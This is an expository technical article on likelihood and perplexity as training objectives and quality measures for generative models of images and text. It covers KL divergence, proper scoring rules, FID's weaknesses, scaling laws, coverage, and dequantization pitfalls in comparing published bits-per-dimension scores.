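# Likelihood as a default training objective and quality measure for generated images, molecules and text

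## What likelihood and perplexity measure

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, molecules or sentences, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution. The training data are draws from an unknown distribution. Training adjusts a neural network until its distribution is close to the unknown one, and generation means drawing from the network's distribution. Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of data, or the probability density if the data are continuous. In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) described likelihood as the de facto standard for training and evaluating generative models.

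Probabilities must add up to one over everything the model could produce. A model can therefore make one image more likely only by making others less likely, which makes likelihood meaningful. The same requirement makes likelihood hard to compute, because nobody can sum over all possible images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) presents the main families of generative models as different ways to avoid computing that sum.

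### From likelihood to perplexity

Autoregressive models, which include most language models, avoid the sum by handling one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Each factor comes from a distribution over a finite vocabulary, which is easy to make add up to one, so the model can compute the likelihood of the whole text exactly. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually comes next at each position in real text. Generation is slow because the model must draw each token and append it to the text before drawing the next.

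Raw likelihoods are awkward to read. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The likelihood of the sentence is 1/1,024, and a fifth token could only shrink it further. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the point with two books: any model will give *War and Peace* a far smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*, simply because it is longer. The remedy is to take minus the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens:

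NLL per token = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | all earlier tokens)]

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. In the example, the four tokens have NLLs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, an average of 2.5. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, here 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. On this sentence, the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing uniformly among about 5.7 tokens at each step.

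The unit is nats for natural logarithms and bits for base-2 logarithms, so a perplexity of 10 is 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits per token. Perplexity is the same either way, provided the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm. Because perplexity is an exponential, reducing it by the same ratio is always the same improvement. Going from 20 to 10 is an improvement of one bit per token, as is going from 10 to 5.

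A model that gives probability 1 to every token that occurs has a perplexity of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, and any useful model has to score lower than that. If a model gives probability zero to even one token that occurs, its perplexity is infinite, however well it predicts the rest.

For images, the usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the NLL in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three colour channels per pixel), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels would score 8 bits per dimension. For discrete data like this, Theis and colleagues use Claude Shannon's information theory to interpret the score as the average number of bits per value after lossless compression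 with a code built for the model. At 3 bits per dimension, an image of this size would take an average of 1,152 bytes instead of 3,072.

### Cross-entropy and the two KL divergences

What does a model gain, exactly, when its average NLL falls? Write p for the data distribution and q for the model's. Three averages over the data matter, given here as sums (for continuous data, integrals take their place):

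Entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Cross-entropy: CE(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Cross-entropy is the expected NLL of real data under the model, and the average NLL on held-out data (data kept out of training) is an estimate of it. Entropy is what the same average would be under the data's own distribution. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio in the last formula into two terms and rearranging gives

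cross-entropy = data entropy + KL(data || model)

The entropy depends only on the data, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Maximum likelihood, which trains a model by raising the average log-likelihood of its training data, therefore amounts to minimizing KL(data || model), the forward KL divergence. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the true distribution gets the best possible score.

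Nobody knows the entropy of English prose or of natural photographs, so a single NLL does not show how much of the score comes from the model's error. Differences between models on the same data are safer to interpret. If two models score 3.32 and 3.10 bits per token on the same text, the second is closer to the data by an estimated 0.22 bits of KL divergence per token, though both scores may be far from the entropy or close to it.

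Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(model || data) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward and reverse KL can differ greatly. For example, if the data are flips of a fair coin and a model expects heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the cross-entropy 1.74 bits, the forward KL 0.74 bits and the reverse KL 0.53 bits. If the model drops tails altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, because half of the data is now impossible under the model. The reverse KL rises only to 1 bit, because the model produces only heads, which are common in the data. Forward KL penalizes a model for missing real data, which pushes it towards mode covering (spreading probability over all the data). Reverse KL penalizes it for producing things that are unlikely under the data distribution.

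Forward KL is the default partly because it is practical to optimize. As Lai and colleagues point out, its trainable part is an average of log q(x) over real examples, which can be computed from a dataset without knowing p. Reverse KL requires log p(x) at the model's own samples, and p is unknown.

### Diffusion models and the variational bound

Diffusion models generate by removing noise. During training, a process with no trainable parts adds noise to an image in small steps until only noise is left. The network learns to reverse these steps by estimating the original image from a corrupted one. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) likens the loss to that of ordinary regression. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network many times. For text and other discrete data, the process can mask tokens instead, and the network learns to restore them.

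The likelihood of the finished image is out of reach here, because the model could have arrived at it along countless noisy paths and would have to sum over all of them. Training uses a variational bound instead, a computable lower limit on the log-likelihood, also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives it by writing the log-likelihood as two terms:

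log-likelihood = bound + KL(noising paths from the image || the model's own paths to it)

The second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log-likelihood. An NLL computed from this bound is therefore an upper bound on the model's true NLL. The true NLL may be lower, but the bound alone doesn't show by how much. Variational autoencoders, an older family of models that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, use the same kind of bound but learn the network that does the compressing.

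Some models provide no likelihood. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real data. The trained generator can produce samples but provides no formula for their probability.

### Three jobs for one number

Likelihood does three different jobs in this field, and evidence that it does one of them well is weak evidence about the others.

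Maximizing likelihood is equivalent to minimizing forward KL divergence. No real network matches its data exactly, so the training objective determines which errors remain. Whether the errors left by forward KL are tolerable depends on what the model is for, and one has to look at the trained model to find out.

A model's likelihood score is an average over held-out data, because a model can raise the likelihood of its training set by memorizing it. By the cross-entropy identity, the model with the lower average negative log-likelihood is closer to the data in forward KL. Theis and colleagues found that, in high dimensions, this closeness is largely independent of how good the model's samples look.

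Likelihood is least justified as a score for a single sample. People use it this way to flag anomalies, push synthetic images towards realism and rank a model's outputs. Generative perplexity, which scores one model's text by the perplexity a second model assigns to it, is another example. The identity doesn't justify these uses, because it concerns averages over real data, and the sample being scored may not be real data.

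Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, illustrates the problem using a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads. Anyone who saw it would suspect a fault, since a normal run has about 510 heads. Each normal run is less probable than the all-heads one, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability. Information theorists call this collection the typical set, and define it as the sequences whose NLL per toss is close to the coin's entropy per toss.

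Requiring a sample's NLL to be close to the entropy, instead of as low as possible, does not solve the problem either. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so even a sequence of all heads passes the test. Theis concludes that typicality may be necessary for realism but is clearly not sufficient. Densities also depend on how the data are represented. Under an exponential distribution, values near zero have the highest density, but changing the variable from x to e^(−x) makes all values equally dense. Theis traces these failures to the fact that likelihood gives the probability of x assuming that x came from the distribution, when we want to know whether it did.

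### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Image researchers mostly judge samples by a different number, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it, on the grounds that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the data and that single samples can dominate it. To compute FID, one passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer for each image. One then takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, for the real images (r) and for the generated ones (g), treats both sets as Gaussian, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

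FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½)

A lower FID is better. Calculating it requires only samples, so it works for GANs as well as for models that have a likelihood. It describes a set of images rather than a single image. In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the experimenters added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to real pictures.

The Fréchet Inception Distance summarizes image features by their means and covariances, which describe a Gaussian completely, but *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) observes that real features are often skewed and fall into several clusters. The same paper also criticizes the choice of features, because a network trained to recognize objects learns to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice at once. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features is degenerate with 2,048 images or fewer, and according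 to *MIND* (2026) the usual practice is to generate 10,000 or 50,000. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that even at practical scales the remaining estimation error can affect comparisons between models. The choice of resizing method or JPEG compression can also affect them, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that in extreme cases degrading the images improves the score.

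The most damaging evidence against FID comes from an attempt to optimize it directly. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image generators to minimize FID and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so the generated images scored better than real ones. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, people still preferred the real photographs to images from the study's strongest generator, whose FID was 0.77.

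FID also misranked the group's own models. Tuning a smaller generator on the Inception features cut its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Versions tuned on the features of newer vision networks produced objects with better structure but had worse FIDs, between 4.89 and 7.71. Yang and colleagues propose averaging over six feature extractors, scaled so that real validation images score 1.00. Their best generator at the same resolution scores 1.89, which fits the human verdict better, though they caution that the new average cannot replace human evaluation either.

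## Deciding whether to use likelihood: the case for it as a default

On average over fresh data, no model can achieve a better log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, than the distribution that produced the data. Most of the case for likelihood starts from this property. The Fréchet Inception Distance lacks it, so a generator tuned on that metric can outscore real photographs.

### A strictly proper scoring rule

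The property comes from the theory of forecasting. A forecaster announces a probability distribution for tomorrow's weather, and a scoring rule assigns a penalty based on that distribution and the weather that occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters who believe p can never lower their expected penalty by announcing a different distribution. It is strictly proper if announcing any other distribution raises their expected penalty. A generative model corresponds to the forecaster, and a training example corresponds to the weather.

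For log loss the proof takes two lines. It uses the fact that log t is never larger than t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1:

expected loss of q − expected loss of p = −Σ p(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

≥ −Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1] ≥ 1 − Σ q(x) = 0

The difference in the first line is the forward KL divergence, so this also proves that the divergence is never negative.

The logarithm is essential here, because rewarding forecasters with the raw probability they gave to what happened would encourage them to exaggerate. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who reports a 70% chance of heads expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who reports 100% expects 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of a standard 2007 article, show that this "linear score" is improper for this reason. A generator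 trained on it would learn to produce only the most common item in its data.

The quadratic score, or Brier score, which dates from 1950, is strictly proper, as log loss is. Its penalty is Σ q(x)² − 2q(observed x), and for an image model the sum runs over every possible image. Log loss needs only the probability the model gave the observed image, which makes it a local rule. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

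The reason is short enough to give. Let the reward be s(q(x)) for some smooth function s. If honesty is optimal, then at q = p nobody can gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so p(x) × s′(p(x)) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes this must hold for practically any pair of probabilities, so t × s′(t) is a constant, and s is a multiple of log t plus a constant. (With two outcomes, each probability fixes the other, the condition is weaker, and the Brier score counts as local too.)

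It is less clear whether locality is a virtue. Bernardo thought that only the probability a scientist gives to the truth should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, since atmospheric scientists often want a rule that gives credit for near misses. Log loss gives no such credit, so a model that puts all its probability on a brightness of 127 receives an infinite loss when the pixel is 128. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes alternatives that do give credit, such as the energy score, which can be estimated from a model's samples without knowing their probabilities. The uniqueness result also no longer holds if a rule may use the slope and curvature of the density at the observed point, as the Hyvärinen score does. That score works even for models whose probabilities have not been normalized. Minimizing it is called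 score matching, and many diffusion models are derived from this method. Bernardo's theorem is therefore mostly an argument that log loss is convenient, though a strong one when there are too many outcomes to sum over.

### No labels, no opponent, and a unit

Log loss needs no human labels, because the next token or pixel in the data is the target. It also needs no adversary. Waghmare and Ziegel note that KL is the only member of a large family of measures called f-divergences that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. GANs approximately minimize another f-divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot be estimated by averaging a fixed score over real examples. A GAN therefore needs a second network, and each network keeps changing the other's task. Maximum likelihood minimizes a single loss, which is simpler and usually more stable.

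That number is also the length of a lossless code. An arithmetic coder, the usual tool for turning a model into a compressor, assigns each possible text its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, whose width equals the text's probability under the model. Identifying a stretch of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so a text with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits. The receiver runs the same model to recover the text exactly.

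A strict count of code length would include the size of the model, since the receiver needs a copy. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out on the grounds that it becomes negligible once a model has compressed enough text, but it would not have been negligible in the paper's own experiments. The test collections hold roughly 100 million characters each, or about 100 megabytes, while a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Code length helps explain what log loss measures, but a large language model is still an inefficient way to compress a small archive.

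### How the loss spread from text to everything else

Log loss suited language models from the start, because text is a sequence of items from a finite vocabulary. Researchers extended it to images by treating a picture in the same way. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) trained a network to predict an image pixel by pixel, and the colour channels within each pixel one after another. The network treated each brightness value as a choice among 256 categories, like words in a vocabulary, whereas earlier models had used a continuous distribution.

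That choice tests the complaint about near misses, because nothing in such a model marks 127 as a neighbour of 128, so the network had to learn this from the data. It evidently did, since *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that the categories were easy to learn and performed better than a continuous distribution. The model reached 3.00 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, which van den Oord and Kalchbrenner presented as a compression score. A year later, *Spatial PixelCNN* (2017) cited text, audio and video models built on a convolutional version of the same method.

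In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 2.50 with a diffusion model, for which the figure is a bound. They call average log-likelihood the default metric for generative models but say most earlier work put perceptual quality first, so researchers working on images have not usually treated likelihood as the default in practice.

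In language, the main reason for staying with log loss was that it turned out to be predictable. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked whether this held elsewhere. They trained Transformers, the network design behind most language models, on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They changed little between domains except settings such as depth and width. In each domain the loss followed one form as the training compute C grew:

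loss = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is a constant that more compute does not reduce. The second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as a power of compute. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, so a small exponent means slow progress. The last column below follows from the exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted; the language row uses results from GPT-3.

| Data | L∞ (nats per token) | α | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
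|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | about 75 times |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Mathematics (extrapolation) | 0.14 | 0.17 | about 60 times |
| Language | no constant in the fit | 0.048 | about 2 million times (whole loss) |

Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the KL divergence, the two parts of cross-entropy, on the stated assumption that an infinitely large Transformer with infinite data would match the data exactly. Under that assumption, models with a billion parameters were within a few nats per image of a perfect model of 8×8 pictures. However, the estimates of L∞ are not always reliable. For mathematics, the fit against compute gives 0.14 and the fit against model size gives 0.28,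 a discrepancy that may come from a training setting called weight decay. For language, even the largest models gave no usable estimate of the entropy.

Predictable scaling is commercially valuable because a laboratory can train small models and forecast how well a large one will perform before paying for it. According to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), the success of scaling laws in language led vision researchers to explore similar methods. Henighan and colleagues' curves show that log loss scales smoothly, but they trained every model with that loss, so we can't tell from their results whether a rival objective would have done as well.

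### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

People train language models for reasons other than getting short codes, so the practical case for likelihood depends on whether the loss tracks what they do want. The evidence that it does is good but has gaps.

In the same scaling study, Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify photographs. Larger generators made better classifiers, even at sizes where the generative loss had almost stopped falling. This supports likelihood as a training objective, because the last small reductions in loss seem to carry a lot of useful information. It also makes likelihood less reliable as a quality measure, since two models with nearly equal losses could differ noticeably in what they had learned.

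Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They took 31 models from different organizations and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recent web text, code or mathematics papers that it was unlikely to have seen. They counted bits per character rather than per token, because the models divide text into tokens differently, and gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. Average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93 with average benchmark score, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, even though the compression measure involves no questions or answers.

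The fit depends on matching the text to the skill. Loss on web text predicted mathematics scores much less well than loss on mathematics papers did. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because there were signs that the models' training data had included benchmark questions. They kept DeepSeek's coding models, which consistently scored above the line for reasons the team could only guess at. All the models were base models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Larger models trained on more data both compress better and answer more questions, so the correlation alone cannot tell us what would happen if someone lowered the loss by other means.

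Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why the link might hold and where it should break. They start from the next stage, post-training, in which developers use reinforcement learning or repeated sampling to draw good answers out of a pre-trained model. The simplest version is Best-of-N: sample N answers, score them and keep the best. It can only succeed if a good answer turns up among the N. What pre-training has to supply, on this view, is enough probability on good answers, and Chen and colleagues measure the shortfall with a "coverage profile":

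Cov_N = the probability, for an answer y drawn from the data, that p(y | prompt) / q(y | prompt) ≥ N

With N = 100, this measure is the share of real answers that the model produces at least 100 times less often than it should, so lower is better despite the name.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so two models with the same KL can have very differently distributed errors. For example, two models could both have a KL of 5 nats per answer. One gives every real answer about 150 times too little probability. The other matches the data on 99% of answers and gives each of the remaining 1% a probability e^500 times too small. At N = 100, the first model fails on all answers and the second on only 1%, though their cross-entropies are identical.

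A low KL guarantees good coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL / (log N − 1), but the guarantee is weak. With a KL of 5 nats, this bound would require about 10²² samples to guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%. The KL of a whole answer also generally grows with the answer's length.

Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood does better than this calculation suggests. Each training answer that a model covers too thinly lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N relative to the true distribution, so a model that fails on many answers has too low a likelihood to be the maximizer. The resulting bound on Cov_N does not depend explicitly on answer length, and part of it tightens as N grows. KL and coverage can differ greatly when an answer is rare. Suppose an answer occurs once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 examples. The answer has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which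 case the simplest maximum likelihood model, which copies the observed frequencies, gives it a probability of zero. This omission makes the KL infinite, even though it affects only 0.1% of the answers.

In experiments on an artificial graph-reasoning task, the KL fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted Best-of-N success better than the KL did, and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with the lowest KL was not the best one to keep. Computing coverage requires the unknown p, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out examples to which another checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability, repeats this for every other checkpoint, and keeps the one whose largest count is smallest. The tournament needs only the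 log-likelihoods that developers already compute.

One artificial task is weak evidence about large language models, and the theory assumes that the training data contain good answers. Still, the argument supports likelihood as a training objective and provides a specific reason to distrust it for choosing among checkpoints. A developer can easily check the second point.

### What the guarantees assume

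Training with a strictly proper scoring rule is guaranteed to recover the true distribution if the data are unlimited, the model class contains the true distribution, and the optimizer finds the best member of the class. Under those conditions the choice of loss hardly matters, because every strictly proper rule leads to the same answer. Theis and colleagues point out that most of the other objectives in use do too. Propriety is therefore a good reason to avoid the linear score, but not a reason to prefer log loss to the Brier score.

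A model class contains the truth if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. No one expects this for photographs or prose. When no setting does, every available model is wrong somewhere, and the choice of loss determines which errors are penalized least. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time, and one forecaster says it never happens while another says it happens 10% of the time. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, the expected excess penalty is the squared error in the probability, which is 0.0001 for the first forecaster and 0.0081 for the second, so the first scores better. Under log loss, the second scores better because the first forecaster's expected penalty is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and conclude that the rule has to suit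 the application.

The coverage theorem depends on the same condition. Without it, coverage may be limited by the KL gap between the data and the closest model in the class. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for classes that contain every blend of any two of their models, but neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form such a class.

Memorization is a risk only when the training set is finite, because the distribution with the highest likelihood is then the one that reproduces the training examples at their observed frequencies and gives everything else zero probability. A sufficiently flexible network can get close to this distribution, and would then be useless for generating anything new. A likelihood-trained model's ability to generalize must therefore come partly from outside the loss, for instance from the architecture, early stopping or passing over the data only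 once. Proper scoring rules also differ in how they regularize on small samples, and log loss is unusually sensitive to rare events.

The remaining assumption is that training reaches the optimum, but in practice it stops when the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues studied this for a simplified language model that learns only its last layer. They found cases where plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, left a coverage error that grew in proportion to the length of the answer, even though the model class contained the true distribution. Rescaling each gradient by its size removed the dependence on length. A guarantee that holds for the optimum of the loss can therefore fail for the model that training produces. Diffusion models depart from the assumption in another way, because they optimize at best a bound on the likelihood.

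Since real projects meet none of these conditions in full, the decision depends on which errors are acceptable in the application. Theis and colleagues contrast compression, where a model must give adequate probability to every plausible image, with filling a hole in a photograph, where one plausible result may be enough. Pre-training a language model for later selection is closer to compression, because later stages can discard a bad answer but can't select one that the model almost never produces. An image generator whose first output goes straight to a customer is closer to filling the hole, so the case for likelihood is much weaker there.

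## Computing a likelihood that can be compared between models

Two likelihoods are comparable only if they describe the same data in the same unit and neither is a much looser bound than the other. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions, and the resulting error can be larger than the reported improvement.

### Why a density over pixels needs noise

Some autoregressive models treat a pixel's 256 whole-number values as categories, but most diffusion models and flows assign a density to continuous values. (A flow turns an image into Gaussian noise through a chain of invertible steps. It computes the image's density from the density of the noise and how much each step stretches or squeezes space.) Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, and it can rise without limit at the few values that occur.

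A model could give every pixel the same distribution, made up of 256 equally weighted Gaussian spikes, one at each whole number from 0 to 255. If the spikes have a standard deviation of 0.001, the density at each whole number is about 1.56, which gives a score of −0.64 bits per dimension. With a standard deviation of one millionth, the score is −10.6. The model has learned nothing about images, and its negative scores cannot be the lengths of a lossless code. Testing on new images does not expose the problem, because their pixels are whole numbers too.

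Theis and colleagues recommend adding uniform noise to the pixel values, a step known as dequantization. Write x for an image with D whole-number values, u for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each value, and q for the model's density. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x)

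The integral runs over the D-dimensional unit cube whose lowest corner is x. It equals the probability that the model's continuous output falls inside that cube. Cubes for different images do not overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most one. Q is therefore an ordinary distribution over 8-bit images, obtained by rounding the model's outputs down.

Evaluating with noise measures the left-hand side, which cannot exceed log Q(x). A model's score with noise can therefore be worse than its score under Q but never better, so narrow spikes no longer help. When the spikes have a standard deviation of 0.001, the spike model's score rises from −0.64 to about 60,000 bits per dimension, because most noisy values land far from any spike.

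Rescaling the data can also distort the score. Dividing the noisy values by 256, so that they run from 0 to 1, multiplies the density by 256 for each dimension. This lowers the score by 8 bits per dimension unless the evaluation adds them back.

### Choosing the noise

The inequality is tight only if the density is constant inside each cube. Suppose a model of a single pixel has a density of 0.03 in the lower half of one brightness value's interval and 0.01 in the upper half. The probability of that value is 0.02, so its negative log-likelihood is 5.64 bits. Uniform noise lands in each half equally often and gives an average of 5.85 bits, so the evaluation overstates the negative log-likelihood by 0.21 bits.

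Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Flow++*, remove most of this penalty by learning the noise. A second network provides a noise distribution r(u | x) for each image, and the bound becomes

log Q(x) ≥ average over u from r of [log q(x + u) − log r(u | x)]

In the one-pixel example, the best r puts 75% of the noise in the lower half and 25% in the upper half, for densities of 1.5 and 0.5. Then q divided by r is 0.02 everywhere, and the bound is exact, at 5.64 bits. In general, the gap is the KL divergence from r to the model's distribution inside the cube. This method, called variational dequantization, also makes training easier because the main network no longer has to produce a flat density inside each cube.

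Ho and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 with networks of about the same size. After 400 epochs, the flow with learned noise scored 3.165 bits per dimension and the one with uniform noise 3.292. Replacing either of their two architectural improvements with the older design worsened the score by only about 0.03.

*Closing the Dequantization Gap* (2020) sorts published results into uniform noise, learned noise and exact likelihood, and finds large improvements from each group to the next. The groups also contain different architectures, so models tested with both kinds of noise are better evidence. MaCow, another flow, improves from 3.28 with uniform noise to 3.16 with learned noise. Flow++'s apparent improvement from 3.29 to 3.08 may partly reflect longer training, because 3.29 matches the run that Ho and colleagues stopped before convergence, while 3.08 comes from a fully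 trained model.

Evaluating a diffusion model with uniform noise tests it on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The model's equations become numerically unstable as the noise level approaches zero, so training starts from a small positive level. The network therefore trains on pixel values with a little Gaussian noise around each whole number.

In *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) evaluate models with the same Gaussian noise as in training, cut off at the edges of each pixel's interval. This truncated-normal dequantization requires neither a second network nor retraining. They tested it on their own copy of the variational diffusion model (VDM), which Kingma and colleagues designed in 2021 for high likelihood. The same network scored 2.78 with uniform noise and 2.64 with truncated-normal noise.

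A mismatch between the noise used in training and the noise used in testing seems to matter more than the shape of the noise. Shen and colleagues use the same noise for both, and their CIFAR-10 results are only about 0.03 bits per dimension worse with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

### Exact values and bounds

Autoregressive models give an exact likelihood for whole-number pixels. Flows give an exact density for the image after dequantization adds noise to it, but only a bound on the likelihood of the original pixels. Papers often call flows exact without making this distinction.

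For diffusion models there are two usual estimates. One is the variational bound, which does not require separate dequantization noise. It includes a reconstruction term, the probability of the exact pixel values given the least noisy version of the image. The other uses the probability-flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation that replaces the random denoising steps with a smooth, deterministic path between image and noise. A deterministic path can be followed in both directions, so the diffusion model becomes a flow:

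log density of image = log density of its noise endpoint + ∫ divergence along the path

The divergence measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart on the way from image to noise. If they spread, the density is higher at the image than at the noise it maps to. Computing the divergence exactly takes a lot of computation in 3,072 dimensions, so evaluators estimate it with random vectors and integrate it along the path with a numerical solver.

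The result is exact apart from those two approximations, and it applies to the slightly noisy image. Converting it to a likelihood for whole-number pixels requires a dequantization bound. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, consider the bound's gap typically negligible. The random and deterministic samplers would produce the same distribution if the network were perfectly trained. Real networks aren't, so strictly speaking the ODE score describes only the deterministic sampler.

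Esfandiari and colleagues computed both estimates for a VDM they had trained on CIFAR-10 for 10 million steps. The variational bound was 2.66 bits per dimension, and the ODE estimate with truncated-normal noise was 2.64. The difference, about 60 bits for a whole image, is close to the smallest the evaluation can resolve. Another table in the same paper gives the bound as 2.65, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over ten runs. For VDM, the choice between uniform and truncated-normal noise therefore affects the result far more than the choice between the bound and the ODE estimate.

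More computation can tighten a bound without changing the model. Instead of taking one noise sample u per image, an evaluator can take K samples and average inside the logarithm:

log Q(x) ≥ average of log [(1/K) × Σ q(x + uₖ) / r(uₖ | x)]

This importance-weighted bound approaches the true value as K grows. Flow++ scores 3.12 on CIFAR-10 with one sample and 3.08 with 16,384. The best model in Zheng and colleagues' ablation goes from 2.60 to 2.57 with 20 samples. A reported gain of 0.03 over an older model may therefore come only from using more samples in the evaluation. Hardware can also affect the second decimal. Flow++'s ImageNet scores were 0.01 worse on one type of graphics processor than on another.

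### Published image scores that do not compare

ImageNet-32, a collection of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, exists in two versions. The photographs in the newer version were smoothed as they were shrunk, which makes their pixels easier to predict. The older version is no longer officially available. Zheng and colleagues trained the same method on both and scored 3.70 on the older version and 3.43 on the newer one, a difference of 0.27, which is larger than most reported improvements.

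Papers usually mark old-version results with an asterisk, but not reliably. Zheng and colleagues list a score of 3.48 for a method called stochastic interpolants as a new-version result, while Shen and colleagues mark the same score as old. In one table, Shen and colleagues also list VDM's old-version 3.72 without an asterisk, next to their own new-version 3.01.

The two scores also come from different bounds. Shen and colleagues' new bound gives about 2.50 on CIFAR-10 and 3.01 on ImageNet-32, but under the conventional variational bound their models score about 2.69 and 3.53. Those scores are worse than VDM's on CIFAR-10 (2.65) and those of another diffusion model, DiffEnc, on the new ImageNet-32 (3.46), although Shen and colleagues trained for far fewer steps than either. They attribute the worse scores under the conventional bound to its reconstruction term, which treats pixels as independent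 once the slightly noisy image is known. Their derivation leaves out a remainder that shrinks as the starting noise level decreases, which they describe as negligible.

Actually compressing the images is a check that doesn't depend on which bound is right, because a decoder has to recover every pixel. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues' model compresses images to 2.57 bits per dimension, compared with 2.72 for VDM. Their model therefore appears to be better than VDM, but 2.57 is a safer figure to quote than one that depends on the choice of bound.

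Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, lowered VDM's CIFAR-10 score from 2.65 to 2.49. The gain is legitimate because the test images stay the same, but it is weak evidence that one model design is better than another. Tables should therefore list scores with and without augmentation in separate columns.

### Tokens, amino acids and whole molecules

The main mistake in comparing sequence models is averaging the loss over tokens. This average depends on how the tokenizer divides the sequence, and a tokenizer that produces many easily predicted tokens lowers it without making the model better.

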